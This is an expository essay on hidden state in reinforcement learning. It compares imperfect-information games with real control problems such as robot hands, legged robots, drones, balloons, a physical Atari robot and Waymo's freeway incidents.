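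Machines that face attackers have more to learn from poker. Suppose a security robot can watch one of two doors each night. A burglar can steal goods worth 3 through door A or goods worth 1 through door B, but gets nothing if the robot is watching that door. If the robot always watches A, a burglar who has noticed this will take 1 from B every night. If the robot instead watches A with probability 3/4 each night, and B otherwise, the burglar can expect only 0.75 per night from either door. A robot that followed a predictable routine would do worse than this, even if it saw its surroundings perfectly.

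Rudolph and colleagues list published applications of game-theoretic learning to radar jamming, network security, aerial combat and pursuit. The list shows that researchers see these problems as imperfect-information games, but it is not evidence that the resulting policies work on real equipment. In *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, Zewe (2026) describes a more modest hope that a system like Ataraxos could someday help people make strategic decisions.

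Drivers also respond to each other. If a car edges towards a gap in traffic, the driver behind may slow down or close the gap, depending on what they think the car will do next. As with a bet in poker, the meaning of the movement depends on the policy behind it. But drivers usually share an interest in avoiding a crash, and there are often more than two of them, so the guarantee for two-player zero-sum games does not apply.

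Driving resembles playing Hanabi with strangers because people may interpret the same signal differently. A flash of the headlights means "go ahead" to some drivers and "I'm coming through" to others. A self-driving car that had practised only with copies of itself could learn a consistent set of signals that no human driver understood.

Games also make it much easier to practise against other players. A poker program can list every possible hand, and Ataraxos could play millions of games in an exact simulator. Sokota and colleagues expect their approach to be useful for strategic problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". A driving simulator would need to model how people respond to the car's policy, including how their behaviour changes as they get used to it. Recordings of ordinary traffic can't fully show this. For example, pedestrians who learn that a self-driving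 car always stops for them may step out in front of it more often.

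## Training with the state visible, acting with it hidden

A simulator must track the whole state to compute what happens next, so an agent learning in one can use information that a real robot's sensors will never provide. This *privileged information* is available in training but not when the agent is used. It usually comes from a simulator, but Lambrechts (2025), in *Partial Observability and Asymmetric Observability*, also counts extra sensors, extra camera angles and records of what happened later. Engineers use the simulator to judge the agent's actions, train an expert for it to copy, and vary the physics it practises with.

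### A critic that sees the state

*Actor-critic* methods train two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. Only the actor is needed once training ends, so the critic can use privileged information. *Asymmetric actor-critic* training works as follows:

1. The actor plays an episode in the simulator using only its observations and memory, while the simulator records the state at every step.
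2. The critic uses the recorded states to estimate the future reward V at each step.
3. For each action, the computer calculates δ = r + γV(next) − V(now), which measures how much better things went than the critic expected.
4. The actor makes actions with a positive δ more likely and actions with a negative δ less likely. The critic adjusts its estimates to make future errors smaller.

*Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017) introduced this method for robots that work from camera images. AlphaStar's critic similarly received information from both players' sides of a StarCraft II game. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports a test of this critic on one map against fixed opponents. Agents trained with it won 82% of their games on average, compared with 22% for agents whose critic lacked the opponent's information. The policies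 had the same inputs in both cases, so the difference came from training.

A critic that is given only the state can mislead the actor, because future reward also depends on what the agent remembers. In the tiger problem, listening doesn't move the tiger, so this critic gives the same estimate before and after each growl. Without discounting, the temporal-difference error δ for listening is therefore always −1, the reward for that action, however useful the growl was.

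A critic that sees both the state and the history can tell these situations apart. Suppose the agent's policy is to wait until one side leads by two growls, which has an expected total of about 4 points. If the first growl comes from the tiger's side, the critic's estimate rises to 8.1. If it comes from the other side, the estimate falls to −12.6. Weighted by their probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15, these estimates average 5.0, which is the expected total under this policy for an agent that has heard one growl.

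Baisero and Amato (2021) proved in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* that this averaging always works when the critic has both the history and the state. With the state alone, the critic generally has no single correct value to learn, because the same state can follow many different histories. They compared the critics on eight navigation tasks, and the state-only critic was competitive on just one. Two of the tasks were versions of the maze in which a priest knows the good exit. At the fork between the exits, the state-only critic gave the same estimate whether or not the agent had visited the priest. Only the agent whose critic received both history and state learned to solve these mazes.

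Baisero and Amato explain that the state-only critic worked for the 2017 robots because their cameras showed nearly the whole workspace, so little was hidden. They also suspect that the state helps because it is easier for a network to use than a long history, not because it adds information, since the history already determines the value that the actor needs for learning. If so, a state drawn at random from the agent's belief should in theory work equally well, though they did not test this.

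A critic that reads the whole history needs a memory of its own, which makes training slower. Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, proved that the critic can use the actor's memory instead. The state determines how the world will respond and the actor's memory determines how the actor will behave, so the critic needs only these two inputs. In a simulated chase between two small drones, this critic learned faster than one with a separate memory, but it was only slightly better than a state-only critic, even in an arena with a wall that could hide the target. The bias that ruined learning in the priest's maze may therefore matter little in tasks where the agent doesn't have to take extra steps to gather information.

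### Copying a teacher that knows too much

In *teacher-student training*, the privileged information goes to a second agent:

1. A teacher learns to do the task in the simulator with the full state as its input, which makes the task an ordinary MDP.
2. A student acts in the same simulator using only the observations that the real machine will have.
3. At every step, the computer records which action the teacher would have taken in that state.
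4. The student learns to predict the teacher's actions from its own observations, and then acts again to produce new examples.

This procedure is a form of DAgger, an algorithm that lets the student practise recovering from its own mistakes. A simpler method, *behaviour cloning*, trains the student only on recordings of the teacher, which may never make those mistakes. Both methods give the student an example of what to do at every step, whereas an agent that learns from reward may have to wait hundreds of steps to find out whether it did well.

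The teacher's examples are not always useful to the student. In the tiger problem, a teacher that can see the tiger opens the safe door immediately and scores 10 points. It never listens, so the student never learns to listen. The student sees the teacher open each door half the time and learns to pick one at random, for an expected score of −45. An agent that learned to listen could expect to score about 5.

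Forcing the student to listen once does not solve the problem. After a growl on the left, the teacher opens the right-hand door 85% of the time and the left-hand door 15% of the time. A student that copies these proportions scores about −18 on average from opening a door, compared with −6.5 if it always opens the right-hand one.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the difference between the teacher's policy and the best copy of it the *imitation gap*. They proved that a student that copies perfectly learns the teacher's average behaviour over all the states that look the same to the student:

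π_student(a | o) = E[π_teacher(a | s) | o]

Here o contains everything the student can use, including its memory. In one of their examples, the student starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end and can see only nearby squares. The teacher walks straight to the goal. The student has seen the teacher go left and right equally often, so it wanders at random until it sees an end. If each end is 20 squares away and the student can see one square ahead, this takes 361 steps on average, while walking straight in either direction would reveal an end in 19.

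Copying first and then learning from reward can also fail. In another example, one door gives 1 point but requires a long code. Three other doors are unlocked. One of them gives 2 points, the other two each take away 2, and the good one changes every time. The teacher knows which door is good, so it never enters the code. Its student can't see which door is good, so it learns to choose among the three at random and loses two thirds of a point on average. To improve, it has to stop choosing those doors and then discover the code by luck.

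Weihs and colleagues' remedy is to have the student copy the teacher only where copying is possible. They train an extra network purely to imitate the teacher from the student's observations. Where this network predicts the teacher's action with confidence, the student mostly copies the teacher, and elsewhere it mostly learns from reward. This method outperformed pure copying, pure reinforcement learning and fixed combinations of the two on a range of simulated tasks. However, the student still has to discover any information-gathering actions by trial and error.

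Another remedy is to limit what the teacher can use. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) trains one network to encode the teacher's observations and another to encode the student's, so that both produce nearly the same numbers for the same state. A single policy learns from the teacher's encoding and later runs on the student's. In a small maze where the student sees only the squares in front of it, the teacher therefore also has to learn to turn and look around. The reward must not influence the encoders, because they would then learn to keep information that helps the teacher but that the student can't see. The method worked well in several simulated environments, but Mammadov and colleagues did not test it on a physical robot.

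The imitation gap also affects AI models that answer questions about images. *Look Before You LEAP* (2026) describes a teacher that received only the relevant part of each image, while its student received the whole image and could use a tool to look more closely. Copying the teacher made the student use the tool less, because the teacher already had the right view and never needed to look for it. A review, *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), suggests that privileged information is riskier the more it presupposes the solution, though the evidence for this ranking of risk is incomplete. For example, the tiger's location is practically the answer to the tiger problem, while a floor's friction is only one of many things that affect how a robot should walk.

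### When copying works better than learning directly

*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) compares copying a teacher with direct reinforcement learning on tasks where observations reveal most of the state. Its theoretical analysis covers a sensor that normally identifies the state but gives an arbitrary reading with probability δ. If the world changes deterministically, a student with memory can combine its readings and soon identify the state with near certainty. Its expected loss compared with the teacher is then at most proportional to δ, however long the task lasts.

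Randomness can make old readings useless. Suppose the state changes completely at random after every step, and the sensor fails 1% of the time. Over 100 steps, the student has about a 63% chance of getting at least one bad reading, and when it does, its memory can't help it work out what the teacher would do. Direct reinforcement learning has an easier goal, because it only has to find the action that works best on average after each reading.

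Song and colleagues tested this on a simulated walker, dog and humanoid. Without motor noise, DAgger got the best results on all three and learned faster than direct reinforcement learning. Behaviour cloning was competitive only on the walker. When they added random noise to the motors, direct reinforcement learning improved relative to imitation and outperformed it at the higher noise levels. Giving the agent more past observations sometimes helped direct reinforcement learning but did not help imitation.

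For a student that had to cope with a noise level of 0.2, a teacher trained with more noise could be better to copy than one trained at that level. The improvement was large for the humanoid and modest for the dog, and it disappeared when the student's environment had no noise. Song and colleagues suggest that a teacher used to noisy motors acts more similarly in similar states, so the student loses less when it confuses them.

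None of these tasks required the agent to take extra actions just to gather information. A walking robot gets information about the ground from every step, even if it is only trying to move forward. Copying therefore suits walking better than the tiger problem.

### Unknown physics as hidden state

Even a careful simulator gets some of the physics wrong. In *domain randomisation*, engineers train the agent on many versions of the simulator instead of trying to build one perfect version:

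1. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws values for friction, mass, motor strength and other properties from a wide range.
2. It keeps these values fixed until the episode ends and does not reveal them to the policy.
3. The policy, which has memory, learns to get as much reward as possible on average.
4. On the real machine, the network's weights stay fixed, and only the contents of its memory change.

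The hidden values are part of the state, as in a Bayes-adaptive MDP, and the agent can infer them from how the world responds to its actions. Suppose a robot pushes a box of mass m across a level floor with force F. The box accelerates at F/m − μg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravitational acceleration. A push of 10 newtons that produces an acceleration of 3 m/s² could mean a light box on a rough floor or a heavy one on a smooth floor. If a push of 14 newtons then produces 5 m/s², the extra 4 newtons added 2 m/s², so the mass must be 2 kg and μ about 0.2.

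Engineers call this kind of estimation *system identification*. When a network does it in memory without an explicit formula, they call it *implicit* system identification. The network does not need to estimate m and μ separately if it only has to choose how hard to push. A policy without memory can't use earlier pushes, so it needs behaviour that works reasonably well for every box.

An agent can use memory to identify a hidden value only if the value stays the same for long enough. *DexMimicAnything* (2026), which trains robot hands to handle objects, draws properties such as friction once for each simulated environment but draws new sensor noise at every control step. The agent can learn the friction and use it later, but knowing the last sensor error doesn't help it predict the next.

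### OpenAI's robot hand

OpenAI tested this approach on a robot hand with five fingers and 24 joints. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018), the hand had to turn a block to one target orientation after another without dropping it. The policy, an LSTM, received the positions of the fingertips and the block, and the rotation still needed to reach the target. The critic also received exact joint angles and speeds from the simulator.

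The simulator varied masses by up to 50% in either direction, friction by up to 30% and the size of the block by up to 5%. It also added delays, small random pushes and sensor errors to imitate effects that the physics model left out. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, took more than 80 seconds over one target or completed 50 rotations. Each policy had ten trials on the real hand:

| Training | Memory in the policy | Median rotations | Mean rotations |
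|---|---|---|---|
| Everything randomised | yes | 13 | 18.8 |
| Everything randomised | no | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Physical properties not randomised | yes | 2 | 3.5 |
| No imitation of effects missing from the physics model | yes | 2 | 3.5 |
| Nothing randomised | yes | 0 | 1.1 |

Memory and randomisation were both necessary for good results. Memory helped only when the simulator's physics varied. Without randomisation, policies with and without memory learned equally fast and did equally well. This suggests that the network used memory to adapt to the physics, not just to estimate the block's speed, which it could not observe directly.

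Andrychowicz and colleagues also searched the network's memory for information about the physics. After the network had handled a simulated block for five seconds, they could predict from its memory, with 80% accuracy, whether the block was larger or smaller than average. This shows that the memory contained information about the block's size, but it doesn't show how the policy used that information.

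The physical comparisons are somewhat uncertain because results varied greatly between trials, with the best policy's ten trials ranging from 1 rotation to 50. The hand also broke often, and Andrychowicz and colleagues tested the policies with and without memory at different times. With randomisation, the agent needed about 100 years of simulated experience to learn the task, compared with three years in the basic simulator.

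Even with all this preparation, the median number of rotations fell from 50 in simulation to 13 on the real hand. Some attempts failed because the block's edge caught in a screw hole that the simulator didn't include, a problem that varying the friction could not prepare the policy for. The team also chose not to use the hand's touch sensors. Their errors were too hard to simulate, and withholding real information from the policy was better than training it on unrealistic readings.

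In 2019, OpenAI used a similar hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. The simulator now widened its range of physical properties automatically as the policy improved. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn, and the learned policy carried out the turns. The hand solved 60% of scrambles that needed 15 turns, but only 20% of the hardest, which needed 26. In simulation, researchers also erased the policy's memory partway through a run. The policy slowed, then recovered over the next few moves, as one would expect if it had to identify the physics again.

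### A new level is a hidden world

Domain randomisation trains an agent in many worlds, but always a limited number. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that this limit creates hidden state even if the agent can see everything in front of it. Many different sets of rules fit its limited training, and it doesn't know which set applies to a new level.

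They call the resulting problem an *epistemic POMDP*. Its state is a pair (M, s), where M is an MDP that fits the training data and s is the current state within it. At the start of each episode, M is drawn from P(M | D), the probability of each MDP given the training data D, and then stays fixed. The agent sees only s. If the agent's prior over MDPs is correct, its expected score in this POMDP equals its expected score on new levels.

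Ghosh and colleagues use the same mathematics as for a Bayes-adaptive MDP, but they focus on an agent that has finished training and will be judged on a single new episode, so it has little time to explore.

They give the example of a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows, which works 95% of the time, or follow a hand-drawn map that always shows where the otters are. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so it learns to ignore the windows. In a new zoo, it may misread the map. If it would read fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it should look through the windows, even though this was never the best strategy in training.

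Ghosh and colleagues also turned image classification into a game in which the agent keeps guessing an image's label until it guesses correctly, losing a point for each mistake. A standard DQN agent always gave the same answer to the same image. This was ideal for training images, whose labels it had learned, but when it mislabeled a new image, it repeated the mistake until the episode ended.

Suppose the agent gives one label a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2. The best policy is to try the more likely label first and then the other, which makes 0.2 mistakes on average. An agent without memory can't tell that it has already guessed, so its best option is to guess at random. Ghosh and colleagues show that it should choose each label in proportion to the square root of its probability, which here means choosing the more likely label two thirds of the time and the other one third. This makes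 0.8 mistakes on average. Always choosing the more likely label would leave the agent stuck in one episode out of five.

LEEP is a practical method that trains four policies on overlapping selections of a game's training levels and penalises them for disagreeing with a combined policy. The combined policy keeps any action to which at least one of the four gives a high probability. In tests on four ProcGen games, with 200 levels for training, it did better than PPO on new levels in three games and about equally well in the fourth.

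In a maze game with only 50 training levels, PPO's performance on new levels fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it started from. LEEP avoided this. But LEEP's four policies only crudely approximate everything the agent is unsure about, and its theory covers only policies without memory. LEEP can help an agent choose actions that work reasonably well across the worlds it might be in, but it does not teach the agent to work out which one it is in.

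A real robot is in much the same position as an agent on a new level. Randomising the physics in training can make it more likely that the real world resembles something the robot has trained on, but the guarantee for the epistemic POMDP still holds only if the true world is among those the agent considers possible.

### Walking over ground the robot cannot see

In work published in 2020, Lee and colleagues trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot from ETH Zurich, to walk over rough ground by having a student policy imitate a teacher policy. The teacher received the shape of the simulated ground, its friction and the forces on each foot. The student received no camera images, only a recent history of how the robot's body and joints had moved, from which it could infer, for example, that a foot had hit a step.

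The real robot crossed mud, snow, rubble and streams, although the simulator had contained only rigid ground. The controller also completed four one-hour missions in an underground robotics competition without a fall. The robot could cross mud without identifying it, as long as it responded well to how its feet moved.

A later version, by Miki and colleagues in 2022, added a terrain map built from cameras and laser sensors. Such maps can be badly wrong, for example when tall grass looks like solid ground. The student therefore used a recurrent network to combine the map with readings from the robot's own joints and body, and a gate controlled how much it relied on the map. The student was also trained to reconstruct the true terrain, which made its memory more like a belief. The robot completed a 2.2-kilometre mountain hike in 78 minutes, about the time recommended for people.

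*Rapid motor adaptation* (Kumar et al., 2021) separates identifying the conditions from choosing the movements. In the first stage of training, one network compresses the true mass, friction, motor strength and terrain height into eight numbers, and a walking policy learns to use them. In the second stage, another network learns to estimate these numbers from the last half second of movements and commands, and the policy uses this estimate on the real robot, where the true values are unavailable.

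In simulation, this method succeeded in about 74% of trials, close to the 76% of a policy that was given the true conditions. A policy trained to walk in all conditions without adapting succeeded in about 62%. Estimating each physical property separately did worse, at about 57%, probably because many combinations of mass, friction and motor strength are hard to tell apart and require the same movements. On a real four-legged robot, the method succeeded in 70% of attempts to walk down the steps of a hiking trail and 80% of attempts to cross a pile of pebbles.

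### Racing drones and balloons

Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich, raced against three human champions in 2022 and won 15 of 25 races. Kaufmann and colleagues trained its policy in simulation and described the system in 2023. Lambrechts lists Swift among the successes of asymmetric actor-critic training. The drone had to estimate its position from a camera and motion sensors, and the errors grew when it moved fast.

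The policy had no memory. A Kalman filter combined the sensor readings over time and gave the policy an estimate of the drone's position and speed. The team recorded real flights, measured how the drone's movements and position estimates differed from those in simulation, and added similar errors to the simulator before training the policy further. This extra training targeted the errors of one drone on one track, whereas wide randomisation would have prepared the policy for many conditions it would never meet. Human pilots can sometimes recover from crashes, but Swift had not learned to do so.

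In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology won a racing competition in Abu Dhabi and beat three former world champions. It used a single forward-facing camera and reached almost 96 kilometres an hour. The race was held outside the team's laboratory, so in that respect it was a harder test than Swift's.

Stratospheric balloons have to deal with hidden state over much longer periods. Loon, a sister company of Google, used balloons to provide internet access. A balloon could steer only by moving up or down to find a wind blowing in a useful direction, but it could measure the wind only at its own height. Forecasts for other heights were often wrong.

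Bellemare and colleagues (2020) dealt with this by giving the agent something close to a belief. A statistical model combined the forecast with the balloon's measurements to estimate the wind at each height and the uncertainty of that estimate. The agent received both as inputs, so its network did not need memory. It could also learn that moving to a new height reduces uncertainty about the wind there. The simulator used historical winds with random changes, so it had access to the true wind while the agent saw only an imperfect forecast.

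In 39 days of tests over the Pacific, balloons with the learned controller stayed within 50 kilometres of their target 79% of the time, compared with 72% for balloons with Loon's previous controller. Swift and the balloons show that a machine can handle hidden state without learning what to remember, if engineers know which quantities are hidden and how to estimate them.

Privileged information can also help robots learn without a simulator. In 2025, Hu and colleagues trained robots on real objects with extra sensors that could, for example, show where a hidden object was. Only the critic, not the policy, used these sensors. The method worked on eight handling tasks with three kinds of robot, and the robots learned to look for missing information before acting. Copying a teacher that always knew where the object was would not have taught them to look.

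## Is hidden state the main difference between games and real control?

The argument that it is has four premises:

1. The first games that programs mastered show the player nearly all of their state.
2. Physical systems hide much of theirs.
3. This difference, and not some other, explains why agents do worse at controlling machines than at playing games.
4. What agents or their designers learn from games with hidden state carries over to real machines.

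Few researchers have defended the full claim. OpenAI's paper on OpenAI Five lists imperfect information, long games and complex, continuous choices as "challenges which will become increasingly central to more capable AI systems". The AlphaStar team stressed StarCraft's "raw complexity and multi-agent challenges". Both teams saw games as preparation for the real world, but treated hidden information as one difficulty among several. Tao and colleagues come closer to the full claim when they call partial observability a fundamental problem in the increasingly complex domains where people use reinforcement learning.

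The history of game-playing programs supports the first premise only loosely. Programs beat the world chess champion in 1997 and a leading Go professional in March 2016, in games where players see the whole board. But Libratus beat four poker professionals only ten months after the Go match, and programs reached expert level in Dota 2 and StarCraft II in 2019. Hidden information delayed success in these games by a few years at most, though Stratego took until 2025. This history doesn't refute the claim, because the information a robot lacks is different from what a poker player lacks, but it shows that hidden state alone doesn't prevent programs from succeeding at a task.

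Hardly anyone disputes that physical systems hide their state. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester say in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that almost every real system where people would want to use reinforcement learning has hidden state. Their examples include wear in a robot's joints, build-up inside pipes and the mood of a person using a recommendation service. People disagree about how much this matters compared with the other things that make real systems difficult.

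### The big world hypothesis

Javed and Sutton generalized the second premise in 2024. Their *big world hypothesis* is that in many problems the world is vastly larger than the agent. The agent can't perceive the whole state, and couldn't store the best action for every state even if it did. It should therefore keep learning as its situation changes, instead of looking for one final policy.

In Atari games, the console has 128 bytes of working memory, while DQN's network has more than a million adjustable numbers, so the agent is larger than the part of its world that changes. A household robot, by contrast, will always be much smaller than the house, the people in it and the weather outside.

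Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, make this idea precise by treating the agent as part of its world. One of their examples is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid in which each cell turns black or white depending on its eight neighbours. An agent would be a pattern occupying a limited region, and the rest of the grid could affect it only through the cells along its border. They proved that if those border cells are exactly the agent's inputs, the agent faces a POMDP with infinitely many states. Making the agent bigger doesn't help, because it remains a finite part of an infinite grid.

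The theorem shows that something will always be hidden from such an agent, but it doesn't show that the hidden part matters. A robot looking for a cup can't see most of the universe, but almost nothing it can't see affects where the cup is.

The hypothesis also combines hidden state with a separate problem, limited capacity. In chess, the whole state is visible, yet no program can store the best move for every position. If robots fail because their networks are too small or learn too slowly, showing them the state won't be enough. To study limited capacity, Lewandowski and colleagues measured how much better an agent predicted if it kept learning than if it stopped. Ordinary deep networks had trouble sustaining this advantage, while simpler linear ones sustained more of it as they grew, so the obstacle in this experiment was the learning method rather than missing information.

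*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) points out that the artificial tasks available for studying continual learning change in unnatural ways and don't represent a small agent in a large world very well. That makes the hypothesis hard to test in simulation.

### Nine obstacles to real-world use

Partial observability is only one of the nine obstacles that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues list, but some of the others may also be problems of hidden state. We can test each one by asking whether it would disappear if the agent knew the full physical state at every moment.

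| Obstacle | Would seeing the state remove it? |
|---|---|
| Systems that are partially observable or change over time | Mostly. The agent would see the worn joint, but might not have learned how to use it |
| Delays | Yes for late commands and readings, no for late rewards |
| Decisions needed in real time | Partly. The agent would still need time to compute |
| Few and costly samples | No. The robot would still be slow and breakable |
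| Training from fixed records | No. The records would still omit actions that nobody tried |
| Many continuous readings and commands | No. There would be just as many |
| Safety limits | No. A robot that sees a cliff still can't learn by falling off it |
| Unclear or conflicting rewards | No. The owner would still have to decide what matters |
| Operators who want explanations | No. This concerns what people know, not what the agent knows |

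Delay is the clearest case of hidden state in disguise. Suppose each command takes effect n steps late. The next state then depends on the current state and on a command that the agent gave n steps ago, so the full state is

(sₜ, aₜ₋ₙ, …, aₜ₋₁)

The agent chose the pending commands itself, so it can recover the missing part of the state by remembering them. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester describe a robot vehicle with slow brakes whose learning algorithm received recent history for this reason. The agent needs to remember only a few steps, but with 18 possible commands and a delay of five steps, there are about 1.9 million possible queues of pending commands.

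Delayed sensor readings are harder to handle because the agent sees where things were n steps ago and has to predict where they are now. Remembering earlier readings doesn't reveal random events that have happened since. Delayed rewards create a different problem, credit assignment, which seeing the state doesn't solve.

In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested most of the nine obstacles on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and walking with two legs, four legs or a humanoid body. They contrast real systems with simulators that offer "full visibility of the system, zero latency, no consequences for bad action choices". Frozen sensors, sensor dropouts, and late commands and readings all significantly lowered the agents' scores. Delaying rewards did not lower scores much until the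 delay reached about 100 steps. If a physical property such as friction or leg length changed after training, the policy often failed completely. Adding irrelevant random readings slowed learning slightly in some cases but did not lower the final score on three of the four tasks.

These results suggest that hidden state matters more than its one line in the list implies. However, the two algorithms tested have no memory in their standard form, so the experiments don't show how much of the loss memory could have prevented. The experiments also can't rank the obstacles, because the researchers chose how severe to make each one, and there is no common scale for comparing a frozen sensor with a safety limit.

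### Does the definition cover too much?

A broader definition of hidden state would cover much more of the list. In a doctoral thesis, Zhao (2025) says the main obstacle is instead that agents generalise poorly to environments unlike those they trained in. But Ghosh and colleagues, with their epistemic POMDP, describe this problem as hidden state too, since the agent doesn't know which environment it is in. A Bayes-adaptive MDP treats unknown rules as hidden state, which also covers much of what makes scarce samples a problem. Even an unclear reward can become hidden state if the agent treats its owner's wishes as something to infer.

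One could object that a definition this broad explains nothing. If every possible failure counts as a failure to know the state, the claim that hidden state is the main difference can't be wrong, and engineers can't use it to decide what to fix.

One reply is that describing a problem as hidden state can be useful if it leads to a new remedy. An engineer who thinks of commands in transit this way would have reason to give the agent a record of its commands. If the hidden state is an unknown floor, the engineer might train the robot on many floors and let it test its footing. If it is an owner's indecision, the engineer might ask the owner, but this helps only if the owner knows the answer.

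This reply justifies the broad definition as a tool, but it doesn't show that the claim about games and robots is true. To make that claim testable, we need to narrow "hidden state" to facts about the present situation that the agent would know how to use if it had them. We could then give an agent those facts, keep everything else the same, and measure how much the gap between its performance in a game and on a machine shrinks.

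Results on this test are mixed. In Tao and colleagues' walking tasks, agents that saw the full state usually did worse than recurrent ones, and OpenAI's robot hand did much worse in reality than in simulation even though motion-capture equipment tracked its fingertips. But the hand also relied heavily on memory, which suggests that some of the physics was hidden from it.

*Evaluating the progress of Deep Reinforcement Learning in the real world* (2021) points out that the obstacles also affect each other. If a system changes during learning, the change may make it partially observable. More samples could help the agent recognise the change, and a better sensor could reduce the number of samples it needs. There may therefore be no single correct way to measure how much of a robot's difficulty comes from hidden state.

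### Playing Atari with a camera and a joystick

A robot playing an Atari game is a useful test because little of the game's state is hidden. *Physical Atari*, by Javed, Modayil and colleagues, describes such a robot, built at Keen Technologies. A camera watches a small screen, and three motors move an ordinary Atari joystick and press its button. Markers beside the picture show the agent its reward. The system costs less than $1,000.

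In the usual Atari software, the game waits while the agent decides what to do, but the physical game keeps running. Displaying an image, capturing it, processing it and moving the joystick take about 165 milliseconds, not counting the time a neural network needs to choose an action. The game draws 60 frames a second, so a command takes effect about ten frames after the image that prompted it.

The agent's input therefore includes running averages of its recent actions and camera images. These averages give it a short, fixed memory that helps it partly account for the delay. It improved at all six games that Javed and colleagues tried, including Pong and Ms. Pacman, in five and a half hours of play per run. The original DQN had the equivalent of about 38 days of play for each game. One robot would need that full time to get the same practice, because a physical game can't run faster than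 real time.

Much of the work went into keeping the machine from breaking. Screws came loose, plastic gears wore out and a plastic connector snapped. After the team fitted metal parts, the joystick itself began to wear out because the robot moved it too roughly. Gentler settings fixed that but occasionally caused surges of current that forced someone to restart a motor by hand. The team then made the system automatically stop a motor and briefly cut its power when the current got too high. After that, the robots ran for about 145 hours of experiments without anyone intervening.

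These repairs were necessary because a learning agent makes a huge number of movements, many of them bad, and real parts wear out. In a simulator, the same movements take only computing time. None of the repairs had to do with what the agent could see.

When Javed and colleagues moved trained policies to a second robot of the same design, the policies did worse in all six games. In Pong, the paddle went the right way but consistently missed the ball by a small margin. Slight differences in the motors or joystick must have changed the timing. In Pong and Kangaroo, they let the agent keep learning on the new robot, and its play improved again.

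The second robot's timing is hidden state under the broad definition, and an agent with the right memory could have inferred it from a few missed balls. But this agent had practised on only one robot, so it had no reason to learn that timing varies between robots. Unfamiliarity is at least as good a description of the failure as hidden state, since more practice on the second robot helped without a better sensor or longer memory.

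The experiments don't show how much harder each physical complication made the games. One could test this by starting with the ordinary simulator and adding a 165-millisecond delay, then the camera, and finally the joystick, using the same agent and the same amount of practice each time. If most of the drop in performance came with the delay and disappeared when the agent could see its pending commands, that would be good evidence for the hidden-state explanation.

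The shortage of suitable machines may also slow progress. In *KlaskTron*, Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues present an open-source platform on which robots can learn to play physical games against each other. They consider infrastructure a key barrier to progress because such platforms are often too expensive or need special facilities. Far fewer researchers can run the same robot than the thousands who can run the same Atari game on their own computers.

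### Waymo and the closed freeway

Driving involves more hidden state than any of those Atari games, yet self-driving cars have done well at it. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports that, in the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Those miles included many blind corners, parked vans and pedestrians with unknown intentions.

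In the same month, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Three had entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 on November 5, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). A day later, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of repeated incursions into construction zones, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The department had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May. Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions.

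There are at least three possible explanations for the construction-zone incidents, and each suggests a different remedy:

| Explanation | What would have gone wrong | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | The car couldn't see that the road was closed until it was too late | Live closure reports, warnings from other cars, slowing down where the view is poor |
| Perception | Cones or signs were in view, but the software didn't recognise them | Better sensors or better recognition |
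| Unfamiliarity | The software recognised the objects but misjudged what they meant for the car | Practice with more kinds of closure, or better general reasoning |

Hidden state could have played a part at Route 101, for example if a truck blocked the car's view of the signs. But road crews put out cones and signs so that approaching drivers will notice a closure in time. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo's recall filing in June described more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed freeway work zones. These repeated failures suggest that the information was often available and the software did not use it correctly.

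The incident on Interstate 280 is even harder to blame on a blocked view. In a traffic break, officers drive patrol cars in front of traffic to slow it down, and they want to be seen. The officers' intention was the hidden state. A human driver would usually infer it from a patrol car weaving across the lanes, while a system that had rarely encountered the manoeuvre might treat the car as a slow vehicle to overtake.

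Unfamiliarity therefore seems the best explanation of the traffic-break incident, and either unfamiliarity or faulty perception seems the best explanation of the closures. This judgement is tentative because the published accounts don't include what the cars' sensors recorded or how the software classified it. If the cars identified every cone and drove on anyway, perception was not the problem. Hidden state becomes much more plausible if no cones were in view until the last second.

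The department's conditions for lifting the ban don't depend on the answer. Potter reports that the department wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. A car can fail to detect a hazard, or detect it and fail to respond correctly.

### Robots that have to remember

The best evidence that hidden state limits robots comes from tasks designed to require memory. MIKASA-Robo (Cherepanov et al., 2025) is a set of 32 simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. In one, the robot sees a ball before cups cover it, then has to touch the cup hiding the ball. In another, it sees a coloured cube, which disappears, and later has to pick out the cube of the same colour from three, five or nine cubes.

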